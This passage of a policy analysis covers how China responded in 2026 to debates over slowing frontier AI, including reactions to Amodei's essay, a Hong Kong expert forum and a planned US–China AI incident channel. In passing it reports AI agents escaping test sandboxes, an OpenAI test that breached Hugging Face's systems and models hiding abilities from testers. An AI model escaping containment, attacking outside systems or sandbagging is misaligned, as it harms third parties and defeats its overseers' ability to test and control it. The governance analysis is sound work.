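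Another guest, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who had attended side events at the UN, said demands for human control had become more concrete because people could now investigate real cases of risks they used to explore through scenarios. Chinese policy changed in the same way when TC260 added reported escapes to the third version of its Framework. Discussion of the subject continued into November, when Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, said in Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* that some models had already shown "autonomous attack capabilities". He considered the usual practice of fixing flaws after release increasingly inadequate.

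### The reaction to Amodei's essay

The breach also strengthened calls in the United States for slower development. In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same case in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it.

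Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down, and that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" and asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China (The Korea Times, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026). Days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models by training on their output.

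The table separates official replies from those of state newspapers. It draws on Channel NewsAsia, ETV Bharat and Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

| Date | Who replied | Official? | The reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Global Times | No, a state-backed tabloid | The essay is a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back |
| 14 September | China Daily | No, a state newspaper's editorial | The three executives' joint stand is a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance |
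| 14 September | Commerce ministry, as quoted by Global Times | Yes | The essay is "further proof" that the US seeks technological hegemony |
| 14 September | Foreign ministry | Yes | "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" disrupt global governance |
| 15 September | Foreign ministry | Yes | Countries should strengthen safeguards promptly so that AI does not get out of control |

Foreign outlets, including NDTV in *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, called the Global Times text an editorial. Stan describes it as a commentary that circulated on WeChat, which would give it less weight. NDTV and Channel NewsAsia also left out Global Times's concession that AI's rapid progress has brought safety risks, ethical hazards and a crisis of 技术失控 ("technology out of control"), which it called a problem for all humanity. The concession appears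 in the Chinese text, which Beijing Daily reposted. Xi had used the phrase 技术失控 in his January speech to the Politburo.

Global Times objected to the order of Amodei's steps, which were to widen the American lead first and negotiate a joint slowdown with China afterwards, on conditions. It also claimed that a world AI industry without Chinese companies would be more likely to lose control of the technology. The claim is hard to assess because the commentary does not explain how excluding them would increase that risk.

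The China Daily editorial was similarly mixed. It said the American executives wanted to blunt China's progress, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. But it ended by asking the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was answering different questions in his two statements, so the contrast between them does not necessarily mean the ministry changed its mind overnight. On 14 September a reporter asked him about Amodei's essay, which included proposals for restricting China. The next day he responded to questions about AI experts' warnings, closely following Xi's wording at WAIC and adding that "no single country or enterprise" could solve the problem alone. Guo acknowledged the risk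 but rejected an American plan for dealing with it. He did not say in either statement whether China would slow down under a plan it had helped to write.

### The Hong Kong forum, December 2026

Amodei and Altman published further essays on 30 November. Both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Days later, three senior Chinese experts responded at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong, according to a South China Morning Post account relayed by the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper.

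Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. He said that "development is paramount" and thought regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. He thought they should limit only systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals.

Gong Ke, who heads the Chinese Institute for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of development rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

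The moderator was Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) listed him as a counsellor of the State Council and a member of a national expert committee on AI governance. At the forum, Xue warned that even the most advanced developers might get no notice before a model broke through its limits. *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish account of the forum published by DonanımHaber, adds that he believed recursive self-improvement had already begun. He apparently preferred continuous monitoring of models to a slowdown.

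None of the three speaks for the state. Gao and Xue have advisory roles that let them present their views to officials in Beijing, but no authority to announce policy. Gong's public statements are close to the official line. In July he praised Xi's approach to AI governance in *From digital to embodied intelligence*, an interview with Lin and Chen for a Global Times series on Xi's global initiatives. The three men's agreement on speed is therefore a fair guide to which views are considered respectable in China, but a weaker guide to what regulators will do.

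Gao's proposal is the most interesting because in it Gao concedes that some systems should face limits, but it would be difficult to apply. General-purpose models often have abilities that nobody designed, so "exceeding the original design" could describe nearly every frontier model, or none if the developer wrote the design broadly enough. The test about goals is clearer, but it might well have missed the Hugging Face breach because, by Zeng's account, the agents kept the goal their testers had given them and chose an unacceptable way to reach it. Xue's warning adds a problem of timing, since such limits help only if somebody recognises the system before it acts.

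Gong's idea of incident reporting would be easier to put into practice. China already requires companies to report lost data and serious network failures, but they might not have to report a model that escaped from a test and damaged nothing. In the Australian case, where there was no duty to report, the government waited about three months for an email. Regulators would still have to define "AI incident", which Gong wanted China and the United States to do together.

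### The argument against slowing down

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". No Chinese official or newspaper has set out the full case against a slowdown in one place. Put together from officials, editorials, company figures and the Hong Kong speakers, it has five premises:

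1. The Americans who call for a slowdown want to protect their own lead.
2. Chinese models are too far behind to pose the same dangers yet.
3. If China slowed down alone, everyone else would carry on.
4. Engineers and regulators can keep AI under control while it develops.
5. China needs the development, so anyone who wants to restrict it should show good cause.

State media focused mainly on American motives. People's Daily Online reprinted a Global Times article under the headline *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Stan reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026) mentions Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million, and its $40 million donation to a group that supports both AI safeguards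 and tighter chip controls.

A bad motive would not make the warning false, however. The Hugging Face breach happened whatever Anthropic hoped to gain from it, and TC260 included very similar behaviour in its own Framework. Staff at competing companies, including OpenAI's head of research and Meta's chief scientist, also signed the July petition. The charge of containment is much better founded, because Amodei openly asked for measures to keep China behind. That gives Beijing a good reason to refuse his terms, but not to refuse a slowdown on equal terms, which none of the quoted replies offered.

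The claim that Chinese AI is behind comes from industry. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether it was advanced enough to face the kind of risk Americans were debating. He accepted the need for balance but said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Kimi K3 scored well below the leading American models at turning software flaws into attacks, which partly supports his view.

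But K3 had also reportedly escaped from a British test environment, so a model can escape containment without being the world's most advanced. The Korea Times column adds that a DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy". Being behind would also be a reason to prepare, because Chinese developers can study American accidents before their own models become capable of causing them. They would lose that advantage by speeding up to experience the danger first-hand.

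This claim is also hard to reconcile with the one about motives. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who say that both sides of the American debate want to contain China because it is closing the gap. If so, Chinese models will soon have the dangerous abilities too. Chinese models may be close to American ones on everyday work and cost but lag in hacking, in which case both claims can be true, but only for a while.

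Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer, made the competitive argument against slowing down in a personal blog post, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu writes the low-level programs that run AI calculations on chips, and expects AI to match him at it within a year or so. He reasoned that delaying DeepSeek's training would achieve nothing, because other companies' models would end his career anyway. He added that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI openly and cheaply available.

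Americans make the same argument. NDTV reports that Amodei called the possibility that China might not slow down the "toughest dilemma" of his plan, and President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". When each side cites the other's speed, the argument supports an agreement between them at least as well as it supports a race. It is also a weak argument against withholding a single model. If Moonshot had withheld K3's weights in July, American companies would have carried on, but criminals would not have had a free copy of K3. The criminals might have used a weaker open model instead, so the benefit would have been a delay.

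Confidence that AI can be controlled is more common among engineers. Gong said in Hong Kong that AI is a system people build, not an uncontrollable natural force. Zeng likewise thinks that enough guardrails would prevent most escapes. They may be right about most escapes, but OpenAI also had a sandbox and staff assigned to watch it, and Xue doubts that developers will know when a model is about to cross a line. If models hide their abilities from testers, as TC260 says some have, a developer may not learn of the problem until it has caused damage.

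Gong's comparison with aviation arguably supports the other side. A new type of aircraft cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified it, and regulators ground aircraft when they suspect a shared fault. China's aviation authority grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, before its American counterpart did. Similar rules for frontier models would let Beijing keep developing AI quickly while stopping a particular model until someone had explained its failure.

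Gao's premise that development comes first is strong in a country where the State Council expects AI to raise productivity across the economy. A general slowdown would certainly reduce those gains, while its benefits are uncertain. But the people who gain from fast development are not always the ones who bear the risk. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's test. Ding Xuexiang said at Davos that nobody can accelerate with confidence without brakes, which suggests that a country that wants to develop AI quickly has more need of a way to stop.

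The disagreement depends most on whether testers can reliably identify a dangerous model before it does any harm. If they can, Gao's targeted limits would be enough and a general slowdown would be hard to justify. Otherwise, a slowdown would at least allow time to develop better tests. The 2026 incidents give reason to doubt current testing, but they do not show how long it would take to improve.

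### Whether anyone in China held back a model

Channel NewsAsia gives one example, from 2023, of China delaying AI for the sake of regulation. Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules for generative AI, then released several major products once the rules took effect that August. The CAC can therefore delay launches across an industry, but those rules mostly covered content, so the episode is weak evidence of how it would handle a model that had escaped from a test.

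No known release in 2026 was clearly delayed for safety reasons. Moonshot published K3's weights despite the foreign test results, and DeepSeek had released V4.1-Flash by 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. The two known cases under October's export registration also went ahead. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 comes closest to a safety delay, but it is unclear whether a test result was the reason.

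In the United States, by contrast, OpenAI paused its testing after the breach. The Standard reports that earlier in the year the US government had blocked new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds, and that both companies complied until it reversed the orders. The comparison is not quite fair to China, because no Chinese model is known to have caused an incident as serious as the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI also had obvious reasons to stop after accidentally attacking another company's systems.

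These accounts include no case of a Chinese developer or regulator pausing, delaying or withholding a model for safety in 2026, though some may have done so privately.

On the public evidence, the Hugging Face breach reached the second level of uptake. Wang and Guo made statements about it, and Framework 3.0 included guidance on the behaviour involved. Amodei's call for slower development did not enter Chinese policy at any level. Gong's proposal for mandatory incident reporting would create a binding duty if regulators adopted it, but in December 2026 it was still the proposal of one expert.

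## International commitments and talks with the United States

In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but they did not publish what would count as one. The agreement gave them a practical need for a definition, and Gong Ke later suggested that they define an "AI incident" together. China had been making international commitments on frontier AI since 2023. Those it made before that agreement consist of principles, talks and plans for institutions, and none requires a Chinese developer to do anything.

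### Two texts from the autumn of 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative opposes terrorist misuse of AI and calls on organisations that develop AI to make their systems more predictable and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The phrase that drew attention in Xi's WAIC speech had therefore appeared in Chinese diplomacy nearly three years earlier. The initiative also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. The United States had tightened its controls on AI chips the day before the announcement. The initiative lists what all countries should do but contains no binding commitments for China.

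Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain, with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and said the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm. This wording is closer to the foreign idea of loss of control than anything in Xi's published speeches. But Britain hosted the summit and led the negotiations, so China's signature is evidence only that Beijing could accept the wording, not that it would have chosen it. The signatories promised to identify shared risks, develop their own policies and keep meeting.

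China stayed out of the more demanding agreements that followed. On the summit's second day, it was not in the smaller group that backed government testing of new models. In May 2024 it attended the follow-up meeting in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement, which named deception and self-replication as ways a model might evade human oversight. TC260 had mentioned both dangers in a domestic document three months earlier, so Beijing probably did not object to the idea. It may have disliked joining a process run largely by American allies when it wanted the United Nations in charge.

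### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation, led by a foreign ministry official, protested against American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

The talks may have contributed to a more specific result on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment, and in May an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to do the same.

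The Lima statement is more specific than the phrase "controllable AI" because it commits both governments to keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The commitment is political and includes no way to check compliance. It was probably easy to make, since neither government had shown any wish to let AI launch nuclear weapons. It does not cover AI that analyses warnings of an attack, which could mislead the person deciding whether to launch. It also does not address how companies train or release models.

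### China's own plan and organisation

At WAIC in July 2025, the Chinese government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. One of its 13 points covers safety and proposes risk assessments, testing, rules that vary with the level of risk, and sharing information about threats and emergencies. Much of this resembles TC260's Framework, and the proposal to share information foreshadows the channel with the United States. The plan addresses its proposals to the world and sets no deadline for China to carry them out at home.

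Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Such an agreement can create legal obligations between members, which none of the earlier texts did. But Li's proposal covered cooperation on innovation, help for developing countries and coordination of rules, not laboratory inspections or model testing. The organisation gives China a leading place in AI diplomacy even if it never works on loss of control.

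### The September 2026 agreement

The new talks with Washington began under Trump. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. He did not think they would be talking if China were ahead in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected to write American practices and values into the guardrails and spread them to the world, which is not how Beijing describes its role.

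Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and they agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line". In an interview the next day, Bessent said the two sides still wanted to discuss protocols so that they could agree on the leading dangers, "whether it's uncontrollable agents, whether it's non-state actors". *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that he also brought up the Hugging Face breach and held OpenAI's management responsible for it.

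Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its list of results late on the 25th, and Beijing published its own the next day. The wording in the table comes mainly from ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both lists. The Chinese reply about the term "super intelligence" comes from Lianhe Zaobao.

| | White House | Chinese government |
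|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Beijing respects the American wording, and further discussion can seek consensus |

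The sentences are otherwise almost identical, so the two governments presumably negotiated them. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and if American officials keep using it that way, the two names cover the same incidents. But many researchers reserve the term for systems far beyond human ability. An official who did not want to report an embarrassing accident with an ordinary agent could therefore argue that no superintelligence was involved, an excuse that would be harder to make under the Chinese name.

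Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports China's commerce ministry as saying that the dialogue comes under the two countries' trade consultations, that He and Bessent lead it, and that its first session took place during the September talks. The foreign ministry had led for China in Geneva. The new arrangement gives AI a regular place in talks between officials with direct access to their leaders, but it also makes AI risk part of the same negotiations as tariffs and chips. Neither government has announced a role for the people who test models.

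The leaders described the purpose differently. Xi said at the White House that the two countries should ensure "the development of AI is always under human control". Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to AFP's report in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After the summit, Trump said he did not want to combine the two countries' AI programmes. Lianhe Zaobao also reports that China's state broadcaster, on one of its social media accounts, interpreted Xi's call to "manage" AI well as a reference to misuse and loss of control.

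On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether a bilateral dialogue, which seemed closer to the American approach, marked a change in China's position. Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should still be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to Washington (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)).

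### What the channel would need to work

Governments built such a system after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, when they drew up a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. China and the United States both later joined it. The convention covers radioactive releases that may cross a border and affect safety in another country. A government must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", provide specified information and designate a contact to send and receive warnings.

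An AI channel needs the same parts. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what the two sides would tell each other. According to the Arabic-language news site Arab48, the White House document also leaves out how the channel will operate and which agencies will run it. The Greek technology site InfoCom notes that the document gives no starting date.

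| Requirement | Reason for it | What the governments have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definition of an incident | Each side must know what to report | None. Bessent named rogue agents and non-state attackers as subjects for discussion |
| Severity threshold | Too low a threshold buries serious warnings, and too high a one suppresses them | None. The September talks reportedly concerned major incidents that affect national security |
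| Named contacts | Someone must be able to answer at any hour | He and Bessent lead the dialogue, but no one has a public role in running the channel |
| Deadline | A warning loses value as the incident spreads | None |

If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese company on a Saturday night and began probing the computers of an American water utility, American officials would see an attack from China on critical infrastructure and have to decide whether the Chinese state was behind it. A Chinese official could call promptly and tell them which model had escaped, which addresses it was using and how to block it. But if the two countries had defined an incident as one that causes damage, the official might wait to see whether the utility failed, or, if they had set no deadline for reporting, might not call until Monday.

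The Americans would also have to believe the caller. A government that had ordered the attack could use the channel to pass it off as an accident, so a useful message would include technical details that the other side could check. Each side would also have to answer the other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had lines for such situations.

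The Chinese government can only pass on incidents it knows about, and Chinese companies may not be required to report an AI system's escape if it does no damage. The mandatory incident reporting that Gong proposed would make the channel much more useful if it covered such escapes.

Even a good channel comes into use only after something has gone wrong. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the China–US AI Dialogue Should Discuss Next"), a Caixin opinion article, argues that the dialogue should turn to what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent had moved some way towards this on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sharing testing methods is easier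 than agreeing on what developers must do, though a detailed test of hacking ability may be too sensitive to give to a rival.

### After the Shenzhen summit

VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that Bessent's remarks in November did not establish whether the channel was working. He had also said that the next AI talks would take place in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Press reports of the summit mention no separate session of the dialogue.

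Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but did not mention chips. The White House had not yet published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

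The next day Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must take part in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not operate autonomously in major military operations, according to a Reuters report relayed by United Daily News. Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but the claim rests on Bessent's account. The Chinese remarks quoted from the meeting refer to human control in general, and neither side appears to have published an agreed text on military AI. In the same interview Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

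On 21 November United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed the next session of the dialogue for 27 November. No public account of the session seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place. There was also no announcement that the channel had opened.

The dispute over chips meanwhile got worse. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Washington had restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. On 1 December China's commerce ministry listed that rule among American measures it said were meant to suppress Chinese AI (United Daily News). On 4 December Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain" (Anews, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026).

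### Why Beijing wants the talks

One reading of this record is that Beijing talks about safety to gain standing abroad and relief from export controls. Safety and trade restrictions have appeared together since the 2023 initiative, in which China called for human control of AI and opposed technology restrictions. On 12 November a China Daily editorial supported dialogue on AI risk but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while limiting high-tech exports. According to the Egyptian news site Elbalad, a Chinese–Dutch statement that month supported both rules on military AI and continued dialogue on export controls. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes equipment China needs to produce advanced chips.

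Beijing also has a strong material motive. The latest American restrictions have reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models, according to Anews. "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls," Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said in the Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

The placement of the AI dialogue within the trade talks is only weak further evidence for this reading. Bessent already led the American side on trade and had taken up AI risk himself, so the arrangement may simply have suited both governments. Talking about safety has also brought China little relief. Washington tightened its chip rules less than two months after agreeing to the dialogue, and Xi still asked Trump for cooperation on AI risk. China has suspended talks over other grievances, including arms-control discussions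 in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. In November 2026, however, it had a tariff truce to protect, which the two sides had extended only to 10 January.

The other reading is that Beijing fears an accident. An escaped agent could damage Chinese networks no matter who built it, and the most serious known incidents of 2026 involved American models, so a working channel would so far have carried mainly American warnings to Beijing. That gives China a selfish reason to want one, even if its leaders do not share foreign researchers' views about alignment or human extinction. It also means that China has given up very little by supporting the channel.

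More than 20 countries issued a statement on AI in September 2026 that neither China nor the United States joined. Signing would have been an easy way for China to look more responsible than the United States, if that had been its only aim. China may have objected to the wording or preferred texts it had helped to write, so its motives remain unclear.

China's domestic measures are better evidence of real concern because they gain Beijing little in Washington. TC260 guidance for Chinese companies described models escaping from tests, and regulators have ordered a mandatory standard for agents. Beijing is probably both worried about accidents and using that worry in negotiations. It is unclear whether it would give up preventing accidents or gaining a negotiating advantage if the two aims conflicted.

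Future events could help show whether Beijing is using safety talks to bargain for relief from export controls. The strongest evidence against this would be a Chinese warning about an accident at a Chinese laboratory before foreigners had discovered it, because Beijing would be admitting a weakness to its main rival. Ordering companies to report escapes to the CAC would also count against it, since Beijing would be accepting a burden that brings no obvious relief from the controls. So would continued use of the channel during a serious quarrel over chips. The bargaining interpretation would be more likely if China demanded chips in return for opening the channel, or lost interest in incident protocols once Washington had eased its controls.

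China's international commitments on frontier AI are so far only statements, the first level of uptake. The incident channel would be a practical undertaking between governments, but developers have no obligations under it until it has rules. The link between the channel and a finding of danger comes mostly from the American side, in Bessent's remarks about rogue agents and Hugging Face. The published Chinese announcements mention no incident.
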